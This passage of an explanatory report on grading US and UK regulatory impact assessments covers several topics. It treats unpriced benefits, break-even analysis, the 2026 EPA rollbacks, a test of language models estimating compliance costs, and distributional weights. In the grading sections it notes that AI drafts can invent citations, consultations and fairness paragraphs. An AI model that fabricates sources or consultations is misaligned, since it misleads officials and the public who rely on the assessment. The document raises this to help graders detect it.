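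Parker's most damaging finding came from Hahn's unpublished spreadsheet. In a summary for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Parker reports that 41 of Hahn's 136 rules had a benefit of zero. One of these required plans for cleaning up major oil spills, and another protected 3.9 million farm workers from pesticide poisoning. Hahn said the study used "the government's numbers", but the zeros came from his own method, which left out most environmental benefits and any benefits the agency had not quantified.

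The zeros could account for much of the headline result. If just over half of the 136 rules failed, about 70 did. The 41 rules with no benefits would fail automatically if they had any costs, and would make up nearly 60% of the failures. Only about 30% of the other 95 rules would have failed.

Parker also accused the studies of relying on undisclosed data, choosing biased samples and treating predictions as measurements. Two of the 185 measures in Graham's data accounted for two-thirds of the 60,000 deaths, which looks more like a few missed opportunities than a general failure. Parker concluded that many of these defects affect any purely numerical scorecard.

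Hahn (2004) replied to the critics with *The Economic Analysis of Regulation*, published in the same law review as Parker's article. His work with co-authors takes a moderate position on unpriced effects. In *Counting Regulatory Benefits and Costs*, Hahn and Litan (2004) accept a description in words when an agency can't quantify an effect, and they want officials to weigh it alongside the figures. But they also want more scorecards, including one that agencies would complete for every major rule. Hahn and Tetlock also allow that an unquantifiable effect may sometimes decide the matter.

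The two sides are therefore close on principle, but they differ over what a missing figure usually means. Hahn and Tetlock suspect that it often reflects poor work rather than a lack of evidence. Two EPA assessments estimated the number of lives a rule would save but gave no money value for any benefit. The agency could have valued those lives simply by multiplying their number by the value of a statistical life, a standard figure that economists derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. One of the two assessments concerned a 1992 standard on farm pesticides, apparently the same rule that Parker cited in criticizing Hahn.

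Both criticisms of that case are fair. The EPA should have put a dollar value on the deaths it expected to prevent, so a grader can mark down the analysis. But a missing figure isn't evidence that farm workers gain nothing, so a grader shouldn't count the benefit as zero and conclude that the rule failed.

Hahn and Tetlock raised a similar objection themselves when Graham and two colleagues claimed that the average benefit-cost ratio of major rules had risen from about 5 to 13 under George W. Bush. They said the ratio left out costly rules without monetised benefits, whose costs came to more than $3 billion in 2003 and 2004 alone. Their own count of failing rules, 14 out of 95, covered only rules with substantial monetised costs and benefits. This avoids treating a rule's benefits as zero because none were monetised, but any unmonetised benefits of the included rules still count as zero.

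In a later comment to OMB, Parker described rules for which the agency had priced only the side benefits and left out the main one because it lacked reliable data. The comment suggests three labels: insignificant, significant, and a primary purpose of the rule. A grader can ask the drafter to assign one to every unpriced effect. If an unpriced effect is a primary purpose of the rule, the net benefit should not settle the decision.

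### Break-even analysis

An official still has to decide what to do about an effect without a price. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends break-even analysis for agencies with serious gaps in their knowledge, while conceding that it falls short of a full comparison of costs and benefits. The analyst works out how much the unpriced effect would have to be worth for the rule to pay for itself:

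v = (C − B) / n

where C is the annual cost, B is the annual benefit that has a price, n is the number of people who receive the unpriced benefit, and v is the break-even value per person.

Suppose a rule on aircraft noise costs $100 million a year. Homeowners gain $80 million a year, which economists can estimate from house prices. The rule also lets 50,000 children hear their teachers better, a benefit nobody has priced. The gap is $20 million, so to break even, the rule must be worth $400 per child per year, or about $2 per school day. An official can compare that figure with what schools pay for soundproofing.

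The answer is sensitive to errors because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers.

| Change to the example | Break-even value per child per year |
|---|---|
| None | $400 |
| Costs are 10% lower | $200 |
| Costs are 10% higher | $600 |
| Only 10,000 children benefit | $2,000 |

A drafter who wants the rule to pass can therefore understate the costs or overstate the number of children, so a grader should check both. The grader should also consider unpriced costs. If the rule also delays night flights, the benefit to the children has to cover that loss as well as the $20 million.

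Break-even analysis is most useful when the value comes out very low or very high. Few people would object to the rule at $4 per child or support it at $40,000. At $400, reasonable people may disagree, but they can see that they disagree about whether the benefit is worth that much per child.

The same calculation works for a repeal. Abolishing the noise rule would save $100 million and give up $80 million in priced benefits, so it makes sense only if the unpriced benefit to each child is worth less than $400. An assessment that reported only the $100 million saving would make the repeal look worthwhile however large that benefit was.

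### Benefits missing from the US rollbacks

This problem is central to a current dispute about American deregulation. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. A month later, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) gives the agency's estimate of the savings as more than $1.3 trillion. The estimate for the September repeal of key limits on power plants was about $310 billion.

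The administration presents its wider programme in the same terms. Its 2026 regulatory plan covers 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before, according to Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). The legal scholar Dan Farber calls the EPA's claims "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), and argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they roll back.

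The most detailed estimate of those benefits comes from *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future. They modelled how the repeals would change cars and power plants, how much pollution would result, and how many people it would harm. They project 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, although that figure includes a weakening of other vehicle standards that the EPA had only announced. They value the health benefits lost through the car and power plant repeals at about $780 billion. Adding climate damage brings the loss to more than $3.4 trillion, which they describe as over five times the cost savings.

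The five-to-one ratio of lost benefits to savings implies savings of well under $1 trillion, whereas the EPA's two claims add up to about $1.6 trillion. The difference may be partly because the EPA's vehicle figure includes trucks, while Resources for the Future modelled only cars and other light vehicles. With the EPA's total, the lost benefits would be roughly twice the savings rather than five times.

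The case against the power plant repeal is stronger than the case against the vehicle repeal. Resources for the Future finds that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal alone are more than double the savings the EPA claims. This health loss accounts for at least $620 billion of the $780 billion total, so the health loss from the vehicle repeal is at most about $160 billion. Whether the vehicle repeal does more harm than good therefore depends mainly on the actual savings and the price put on climate damage.

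The EPA also argues that Congress never gave it the authority to set these vehicle standards. If that is right, even enormous benefits could not justify keeping them. But the $1.3 trillion in savings would then be irrelevant too, and an agency that advertises the savings should also report the losses. If an agency reasonably thinks a health estimate is too uncertain to include in the total, it can still publish a range, or give the added tonnes of pollution so that readers can calculate a break-even value per tonne.

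### Precise figures from borrowed inputs

A figure in the total may depend on a number from another source. Shrader and Mechanick explain that agencies often take a parameter from published research, such as how much demand falls when a price rises, and sometimes adopt a whole analysis with few changes. This is sound as long as the research measured something close enough to what the rule affects.

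The catfish inspection rule shows why the numbers in an assessment need checking. Its analysts used chicken's salmonella rate to estimate how many illnesses the rule would prevent. The assessment therefore quantified an outcome, as most scorecards require, but the estimate exceeded the number of recorded cases, and a rule can't prevent more illnesses than occur. Because many cases of food poisoning go unreported, the analysts could have adjusted the recorded number upward, but they would have needed evidence about catfish.

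A wide range can also look more precise than it is. The Food and Drug Administration estimated that its 2015 rule on animal food would bring $10.1 million to $138.8 million in benefits a year. Both ends are stated to the nearest $100,000, although one is nearly 14 times the other. Ellig points out that the agency had no empirical evidence of benefits for livestock and relied on an expert survey. The agency could have described the estimate more honestly as "somewhere between $10 million and $140 million, partly from expert opinion," but that description might well have scored lower.

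### Cost estimates from language models

Language models can supply a number for almost any blank in an assessment. Will Rinehart (2025) tested this in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company facing a new rule and estimate the hours of work in the first year and in each later year. Two of the rules were from California, one on privacy risk assessments and the other on automated decisions. The third, proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, would require developers of advanced AI to report to the bureau.

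| First-year hours per company | Official figure | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| BIS reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources, which suggests that governments underestimate them. The results support this better for later years than for the first. For risk assessments, officials expected 18 to 36 hours in each later year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two models 150 to 240. In the first year, ChatGPT's ranges overlap with both Californian figures, and its BIS estimate is below the official one. Claude's BIS estimate is four times ChatGPT's, so an agency could get a very different cost estimate by switching models.

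The official BIS figure is also less certain than it looks. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 companies to report. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

Nobody in this test measured how long companies actually took, so the test can't show whether the models' or the officials' estimates were more accurate. Official estimates are also a poor standard. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The review found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agreement between two models doesn't show that they are accurate either, because both may have learned from the same law firms'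 websites.

Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a rough check. The longer-term hope is that models could simulate many kinds of business, as researchers have simulated 1,052 real people from interviews with them. Rinehart had no such interviews and instead gave the models a role to play. Newer models are far more capable, but they would still need data on what firms spend. For now, a large gap between a model's estimate and an agency's is a good reason to ask the agency how it got its number.

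### Tracing a figure to its source

Tracing means following a number back through each calculation until it reaches a measurement, someone's judgement or nothing at all. California's estimate for privacy risk assessments, $207 million in the first year, is a good one to practise on:

1. **Pick a figure that could change the decision.** In the aircraft noise example, an error of $20 million in the costs would be enough.
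2. **Write out the calculation.** California multiplied 120 hours by $56.40 an hour and by the number of businesses. It did this for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under its privacy law, then averaged the three results.
3. **Find the origin of each input.** The 120 hours came from conversations with people in the industry. The $56.40 is a plain average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which assumes that each group does a third of the work.
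4. **Ask whether the source fits.** The wages are for employees. Rinehart notes that a small firm may have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, which raises its cost from $6,768 to $17,760.
5. **Redo the arithmetic.**
6. **Compare the result with something observed,** such as the number of recorded illnesses in the catfish case.
7. **Change the weakest input** and see whether the conclusion survives.

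Rinehart's article contains an arithmetic error. It uses the official figures to put the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion, but those figures are $207 million for the first year and at most $62 million for each year after that. The nine later years add at most $558 million, so the total can't exceed $765 million even before discounting. For automated decisions, the same calculation gives at most $3.1 billion, while the article gives $28.3 billion. With Rinehart's 2% discount rate, both published ranges are almost exactly ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The totals based on the models' hours seem to contain the same error, so the totals can still be compared with each other, but the dollar amounts are wrong.

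Those totals would have earned full credit on a checklist because they have a range, a time period and a discount rate. A score can also stay that high despite several other errors.

| Error | Why the score stays high | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The figure has a source beside it | Open the source and look for the number |
| Borrowed parameter | The source is real and the number is copied correctly | Compare what the study measured with what the rule affects |
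| False precision | An exact figure looks better documented than a rounded one | Find the range of the least certain input |
| Arithmetic slip | Every required total is present | Recalculate from the inputs |
| Missing effect | Every effect on the list has a price | Ask the people the rule affects what is not on the list |

Invented citations are a particular risk in AI drafts, because a language model can produce a plausible title, author and journal for a study that doesn't exist. Even a real study may not contain the number attributed to it. A peer-reviewed study may also be poor, and Shrader and Mechanick note that agencies must prefer peer-reviewed work to working papers, however weak the journal's standards are.

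If a figure can't be traced to a source, the grader should treat the effect as unpriced rather than as zero. Suppose this applies to $30 million of the $80 million in the aircraft noise example. The priced benefits fall to $50 million, and the break-even value rises from $400 to $1,000 per child. That value now has to cover both what the children gain and whatever the unpriced benefit is worth.

An AI grader with access to the sources could do much of this work, including opening each citation and redoing each calculation. It would have more trouble judging whether chicken is a fair substitute for catfish, and the agency should get that answer from someone who knows how both are handled from production to the consumer.

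## Checking who gains and who loses

Even when every figure in an assessment is right, the net benefit doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a rule gives $120 million a year to households with twice the median income and costs households with half the median income $100 million a year. The net benefit is $20 million a year. It would be the same if the poorer households gained the $120 million and the richer ones lost the $100 million. An official who sees only the net benefit can't tell these two rules apart, although many people would support one and oppose the other.

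### The argument for leaving distribution out

Economists usually defend the plain total with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed around 1940. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. In the example, the richer households could pay the poorer ones $110 million, which would leave each group $10 million ahead. But the test doesn't require any payment, and without one the poorer households are $100 million worse off.

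Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, explain why some economists think regulators should choose the rule with the largest total net benefit and leave fairness to the tax system. Taxes and cash benefits can redistribute money more cheaply and precisely than regulation can. A rule on air pollution helps everyone who lives in the area, rich or poor, whereas a government can send a cheque only to poor households.

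Critics doubt that the compensation ever arrives. Tax and welfare systems are very hard to reform, and adjusting them after every new rule would be expensive. Some of the groups that governments want to protect, such as children and minorities, aren't defined by income, so cash payments may not reach them or make up for damage to their health. The public is also often more willing to redistribute by means other than taxes, according to evidence cited by Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*

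Each assessment should record who gains and who loses from a rule, even if officials choose rules by their total net benefit. There is a good argument that may justify choosing them that way, since a group that loses from one rule may gain from the next. If so, officials should look at the combined effect of many rules before they compensate anyone, and they can't work out that effect without a record of who gained and who lost from each rule.

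### How often assessments cover it

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, agencies should separately describe how costs and benefits fall on different groups, such as people of different incomes, races or regions. Few do this well. Ellig found a reasonably thorough account of who receives the benefits for 27 of the Report Card's 130 rules (21%) and of who bears the costs for 40 (31%). The assessments had little or nothing on who benefits for 31 rules, and little or nothing on who bears the costs for 13.

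Robinson and colleagues looked for numbers on who gained and who lost in the assessments of 24 environmental, health and safety rules that the White House reviewed between October 2009 and September 2013. These assessments should have been among the best available, because the agency had estimated both costs and health benefits for every rule. Only three, all on air pollution, estimated how the health gains were divided by race, income or education. None showed how the costs were divided among groups of people.

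Costs are harder to trace than benefits. A power company that has to fit a filter may raise its prices, hold down wages or accept a lower profit, so the cost may fall on customers, workers or shareholders. Agencies usually traced the cost only as far as the company. US law requires them to look separately at the costs to small businesses and to state and local governments, which may be why Ellig found more good accounts of costs than of benefits.

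Many agencies simply stated that they expected no harm to the health of minorities, poor people or children. Such a statement can be true and still leave out the main effect. For example, a rule that raises everyone's electricity bills and cleans the air mostly in wealthy suburbs doesn't harm poor people's health, but it makes them pay for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

In the largest comparison, Cecot and colleagues examined 907 assessments from 2016 to 2020. They counted only distributional analyses that covered groups of people, such as low-income households, rather than types of business.

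| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments in the sample | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Examined in detail | 45 | 92 | 98 |
| With a distributional analysis | 17 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 15 (7%) |
| Net benefits for a particular group | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Income weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The three percentages don't show which government does best, because the researchers searched differently in each place. For the US, they read only the assessments that put a money value on some costs and some benefits, and 17 of those 45 (38%) had a distributional analysis. The 155 they didn't read may have contained a few more. Cecot and colleagues also point out that a low rate isn't always a fault, since some rules affect everyone in much the same way.

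In five years, only three assessments in the sample gave a group's net benefits. One assessed a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands, another assessed that rule's withdrawal, and the third assessed EU limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens. The Biden administration made equity a priority, but none of the eight distributional analyses that Cecot and colleagues found from its first two years gave a group's net benefits. Seven of the eight discussed environmental justice.

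*Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* examines 187 US regulatory analyses from 2003 to 2021. About 20% calculated some benefits by group, and 19% some costs. But the benefits were typically broken down by groups of people and the costs by types of business. If an assessment reports benefits for low-income residents and costs for small refineries, a reader can't subtract one from the other to find out whether either group is better off.

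Average values can also hide a loss. Agencies generally value a reduction in risk at the same amount for everyone, although poorer people tend to be willing to pay less for it. Suppose a rule raises each household's bills by $300 and reduces its risk by an amount worth $500 on average. The assessment would show every household gaining $200, but a poor household willing to pay only $200 for the extra safety would be $100 worse off by its own reckoning. Few agencies would want to give up using one value for everyone, because it avoids treating a poor person's life as worth less, but it makes a table of gains by income group misleading.

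Agencies largely neglected the presidential orders on distribution. In *Regulation and Distribution* (2018), the law professor Richard Revesz blamed weak enforcement, since OIRA checks cost-benefit analysis but no comparable office enforced these orders. He proposed a permanent body, drawn from many agencies, to deal with rules that seriously harm particular groups, such as towns that lose a large share of their jobs. Robinson and colleagues suspect that agencies also lack data and fear what a fuller analysis might reveal, but they couldn't test this because agency staff were unwilling to speak on the record.

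### How the average hides the gap

A missing distributional analysis barely affects the Report Card total. In the current layout, the question of who receives the benefits is one of six sub-questions under benefits, and the question of who bears the costs is one of five under costs. This is the result for an assessment that earns 0 on those two and 5 on everything else:

| Criterion | Calculation | Score |
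|---|---|---|
| Problem | All 5s | 5.00 |
| Alternatives | All 5s | 5.00 |
| Benefits | (5 × 5 + 0) / 6 | 4.17 |
| Costs | (4 × 5 + 0) / 5 | 4.00 |
| **Total** | | **18.17** |

An assessment that ignores distribution completely loses about 1.8 points out of 20. With full marks elsewhere, it could have scored slightly higher before rounding than the best of Ellig's 130 rules, which scored 18. Ellig's team rounded each criterion to a whole number, so the two would have tied after rounding. Before 2013, the team put both distribution questions in a single criterion with nine sub-questions, so an assessment with zeros on both would have lost just one point after rounding.

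A grader should therefore report the two distribution scores next to the total, whether or not the procedure also sets a minimum for them.

### Weighting gains and losses by income

Some economists want the total itself to reflect who gains. An extra $100 matters more to a family that is behind on its rent than to a millionaire, so they multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight:

w = (y / m)⁻ᵉ

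where y is the group's income, m is the median income, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If e is 0, every dollar counts the same. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 used 1.4. For the rule at the start of this section, the weight is 2⁻¹·⁴, or 0.379, for the richer households and 0.5⁻¹·⁴, or 2.639, for the poorer ones:

($120 million × 0.379) − ($100 million × 2.639) = −$218 million

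Weighting turns the rule's $20 million gain into a $218 million loss. If the richer households paid the poorer ones $110 million, each group would gain $10 million and the weighted total would be a gain of about $30 million. The weighted result depends heavily on whether the richer households actually pay this compensation, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require.

The value of e is open to dispute. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, while the Green Book itself assumes 1.0 for discounting. The next table shows how different values affect the results for two rules. Both cost the poorer households $100 million, but the second gives the richer households $500 million.

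| e | Net benefit, $120 million gain | Net benefit, $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | +$20 million | +$400 million |
| 1.0 | −$140 million | +$50 million |
| 1.4 | −$218 million | −$74 million |
| 1.5 | −$240 million | −$106 million |

The choice of e hardly matters for the first rule, since any value above about 0.13 makes the total negative, but the outcome for the second rule depends on it. The second rule also shows the best argument against weights, which is that a government could adopt the rule and compensate the losers. The richer households gain five times what the poorer ones lose, so a government that rejects the rule gives up $400 million. Weights therefore make most sense where compensation is unlikely.

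Supporters answer that the unweighted total isn't neutral either, because it counts every dollar equally and richer people can offer more dollars for what they want. Shrader and Mechanick describe weighting as standard in modern economic models of welfare and report that large groups of academic economists backed it in 2023. Specialists in traditional cost-benefit analysis supported many of the other changes to the circular but opposed weighting.

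The Mercatus Center proposes that analysts set out who gets what and who loses what, separately from the cost-benefit analysis, and leave elected or appointed officials to judge whether the result is fair. This lets readers see the judgement, which a single weighted total can hide in the value of e.

Income weights don't always favour regulation. Robinson and colleagues note that environmental rules may raise the price of things like electricity, which take a larger share of a poor family's budget, while richer people may value the cleaner environment more. The weights would count against such a rule and in favour of repealing it.

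Cecot and colleagues sensibly want assessments to give each group's gains and losses first. They don't object to adding a weighted total if the method is clear, and calculating that total requires the figures for each group anyway.

### The 2023 US guidance and British practice

President Biden began revising Circular A-4 with Executive Order 14094 in 2023. The new text, issued that November when Revesz was in charge of OIRA, allowed income weights for the first time. President Trump has since revoked the order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and OMB reinstated the 2003 circular, which doesn't mention weights. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* also replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version. A grader of a current US rule shouldn't deduct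 points for a lack of weights, but can still deduct points if the assessment doesn't describe who gains and who loses.

In 2023, OMB justified weights by saying that Britain had used them "for two decades". British guidance has encouraged them since 2003 and has asked analysts to explain any decision not to use them. But Cecot and colleagues found weights in only five of the 489 British assessments they examined, all from the same department. Four of the five were for policies meant mainly to move money to people on low incomes, through help with energy bills or a higher minimum wage. The sample left out taxes and public spending, where weights may be more common, but OMB was writing about regulation.

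The British examples also show how weights can go wrong. The 2018 assessment of a discount on energy bills gave each pound a weight of 5.3 for the poorest tenth of households and 0.3 for the richest tenth, but Cecot and colleagues found no analysis of who paid for the discount. The 2019 assessment of the minimum wage weighted the gain to workers, which came to £922 million, but did not weight the £709 million cost to businesses.

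An assessment that weights poor households' gains but not their losses can show a net benefit where none exists. Suppose a policy takes £100 from one poor household and gives it to another, and the weight for both is 2.5. If the analyst weights only the gain, the assessment shows a benefit of £250, a cost of £100 and a net benefit of £150, although the two households together are no better off. The same error can occur when assessing a wage increase, because businesses may pass on part of it in their prices and some of their customers are poor.

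The minimum wage assessments also assumed that hardly anyone would lose a job. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs. The British increases were a different policy, so the American figure doesn't prove the assumption wrong. But if low-paid workers did lose jobs, their losses would need the same high weight as the other workers' gains, so the assumption matters more in a weighted analysis than in an unweighted one.

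Britain is moving further towards distributional weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) includes distributional effects in its definition of social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its stronger advice to examine these effects and to use weights where relevant. The previous advice had little effect on regulatory assessments for two decades, so a grader shouldn't assume that new British assessments follow the current advice.

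### What to ask of an AI draft

A language model can add a paragraph about fairness to any assessment, such as this invented one:

> The Department has carefully considered the effects of this rule on vulnerable and underserved communities. It does not expect the rule to have disproportionate adverse effects on any group.

Cecot and colleagues did not count a bare mention of distribution, or a conclusion without any examination behind it, as an analysis, and graders of AI drafts shouldn't either. A paragraph that offers no more than that deserves at most a 1 on the Report Card's scale. A draft that shows what the rule costs households at each income level should score well, even if it never uses the word "equity".

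The draft should name the groups and give figures for each. Take the narrower version of the brake rule, which covers only trains that carry chemicals, costs $40 million a year and prevents $50 million of damage. A useful answer might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Group | Gains | Pays | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who live near the line | $35 million | $0 | Census data for the area a spill could reach |
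| Farms and factories that buy the chemicals | $0 | $30 million | Freight prices before and after an earlier safety rule |
| Railway owners | $15 million | $10 million | Accident and repair costs from company accounts |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **$40 million** | |

The columns must add up to the totals in the rest of the assessment, which is a quick check on a draft that a model wrote in pieces. The table also shows that the buyers lose $30 million, which officials couldn't tell from the net benefit of $10 million alone. If many of the buyers are small farms, officials might give the railways longer to fit the brakes.

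The figure a model is most likely to guess is the share of the cost that railways pass on to customers, which is three-quarters here. If the true share were one-quarter, customers would pay only $10 million and the railway owners would be $15 million worse off. A grader should ask where the share came from and how the table changes if it is wrong. Each group also needs a description, because "people who live near the line" could be rich or poor. Census data can show which.

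Some of the evidence has to come from the people affected. Residents may know that the nearest fire crew takes 40 minutes to arrive, or that the line floods every spring, facts that may not be in any document the model has read. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards a People-centered Regulatory Democracy* (2026), James Goodwin proposes that agencies plan public involvement for each rule, then publish what they did and how it affected the rule. No US agency has to do this now, but a grader can ask for much the same information: whom the agency spoke to, when, what those people said and what changed as a result.

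Names and dates matter because a model can invent a consultation. If someone asks it to describe the concerns of railway workers, it will produce a plausible paragraph even if no workers were consulted. Most models tend to side with labour unions least often, so the invented version may also omit objections the workers would have raised.

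## What a high score predicts about a rule

Graders score an assessment by reading documents, so finding out whether the score predicts anything about the rule requires comparing it with outside evidence, such as a court ruling or the amount that companies actually spent. Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, call a scorecard a content test because it uses only what the analysts could have known when they wrote. An outcome test compares the analysts' forecasts with later events. Harrington and Morgenstern suggested linking Hahn's checklist data to what happened to each rule afterwards, and researchers have since tried this with court rulings.

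### Better analysis and court rulings

Carrigan and colleagues studied 126 of the Report Card's rules, from 38 agencies. They looked up every section of the Code of Federal Regulations that each rule had added or changed, and counted the rule as a loss if a court had invalidated any of those sections. Courts had invalidated at least part of 23 rules, or 18%.

The researchers then ran a probit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes/no event:

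Pr(loss) = Φ(a + b·Q + c·U + d·Q·U + controls)

Q is the analysis score out of 20. U is 1 if the agency explained how it used the analysis and 0 if it didn't. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. The effect of Q depends on b for rules without an explanation and on b + d for rules with one. The 20 or so controls include the number of public comments, whether the rule's costs or benefits exceeded $1 billion a year, the agency's political leaning, and what the statute required the agency to consider.

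Without the Q·U term, neither the score nor the explanation was significantly associated with losing. With the term included, each additional point on the score was associated with a 3.7 percentage-point lower chance of losing where the agency had explained its use of the analysis. An increase of one standard deviation (2.84 points) was associated with a chance 10.5 percentage points lower. Where the agency had given no explanation, the score had no detectable association with losing.

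When an analysis scored 5 or less, agencies that explained how they used it had a clearly higher risk of losing in court than those that didn't, perhaps because an explanation gives judges a reason to read the analysis. This fits what 25 senior officials told Ellig in interviews published in 2019. They generally thought good analysis helps an agency in court, and several said it helps more when the agency has relied on it.

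### How much weight the court result can bear

Carrigan and colleagues got similar results with and without controls, which is reassuring. But the regression with controls has only 23 losses and nearly as many controls, so a few different rulings could have changed the estimates. The choice of grader also matters, because two graders' totals typically differ by 2.3 points, which corresponds to 8 or 9 percentage points of risk.

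The study also treats a rule that nobody challenged the same as one that a court upheld. Most of the Interior Department's rules in the sample set annual limits on hunting migratory birds, which are seldom controversial, and courts never overturned one. The officials Ellig interviewed mostly thought that a rule's cost and controversy, rather than the quality of its analysis, determine whether anyone sues. The Report Card also graded the analysis of the proposed rule, while courts ruled on the final version, whose analysis may have been better.

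The law has changed since agencies proposed these rules between 2008 and 2013. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), every Supreme Court justice agreed that agencies should normally consider costs if the statute allows it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges may now examine economic analysis more closely, which could strengthen the link between scores and court rulings, or they may decide more cases on the meaning of the statute, which could weaken it.

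Statutes may also affect the scores. Bull and Ellig, in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, found that agencies analyse costs and benefits more thoroughly when a statute requires it, and that courts examine the analysis more closely when the statute lists specific costs and benefits. Agencies that had already been in court over their analysis were also more thorough. A high score may therefore partly reflect a demanding statute or earlier litigation. Carrigan and colleagues controlled for the main statutory requirements, but an observational study can't rule out every such cause.

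Even if a score perfectly predicted court rulings, it would not show that a rule works. Judges review the agency's reasoning, so the freight train rule could survive in court and still prevent no derailments. Carrigan and colleagues cite Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi, who reviewed 38 court decisions and found that courts generally check whether an analysis omits an entire category of costs or benefits. Graders using a checklist look for much the same thing, so they may agree with courts partly because both reward completeness.

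Preamble length was one of the controls, and rules with longer preambles were less likely to lose in court. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that a longer preamble may contain a fuller justification, which is plausible for text that lawyers had to write and check. But a language model can triple the length of a preamble in minutes without adding a reason, so if graders of AI drafts treat length as a sign of care, they will reward padding.

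### Forecasts compared with what happened

A more direct test is to compare an assessment's forecasts with the results several years later. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) did this for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or inside the forecast's range. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) also used a 25% margin, for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996.

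| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules** | | | | |
| Reduction in pollution or risk | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| **OMB, 47 rules** | | | | |
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

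The abstract of the 1999 paper reports six underestimates of total cost, but the paper's results show two underestimates and six rules that the researchers couldn't judge.

Forecasts of total cost were often too high because companies didn't fully comply. Suppose the brake rule's assessment forecasts a cost of $90 million a year and five fewer derailments, or $18 million per derailment prevented. If railways fit the brakes to only half their trains, the cost might be $45 million and the reduction 2.5 derailments. The forecast total cost would then be twice the actual cost, but the forecast cost per derailment prevented would be right. The cost was lower because the railways had bought only half the forecast safety improvement, so a critic who looked only at total cost would wrongly conclude that the agency had exaggerated the burden.

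The two reviews seem to disagree about whether rules turn out better or worse than forecast. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the cost per unit of reduction twice as often as they underestimated it, so rules tended to be better value than forecast. OMB found that forecasts overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules and underestimated it for 14. Much of the disagreement comes from which rules each review included. The earlier study, by Harrington and colleagues, included seven cases from state and foreign agencies, which overestimated unit costs in six of them. OMB left such cases out. For the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, the earlier study found no systematic bias in unit costs.

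OMB's figures overstate how accurately agencies forecast benefits. Twelve of the 18 accurate forecasts were for pesticide bans, which deliver the expected reduction almost by definition. Excluding all 13 pesticide rules leaves 26 rules with a comparison, and agencies overestimated the benefits of 18 of them. For three OSHA rules, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation, the later study found no benefits.

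The government overestimated the benefits of the high-mounted brake light on cars by a factor of eight and underestimated its cost by half, so the benefit-cost ratio was 16 times too high. The light was still very good value. OMB argues from such cases that even a large error may leave the right decision unchanged. That is true when benefits far exceed costs, but the brake rule has a narrower margin. If its benefit fell 30% short of the forecast $125 million, the remaining $87.5 million would not cover the $90 million cost.

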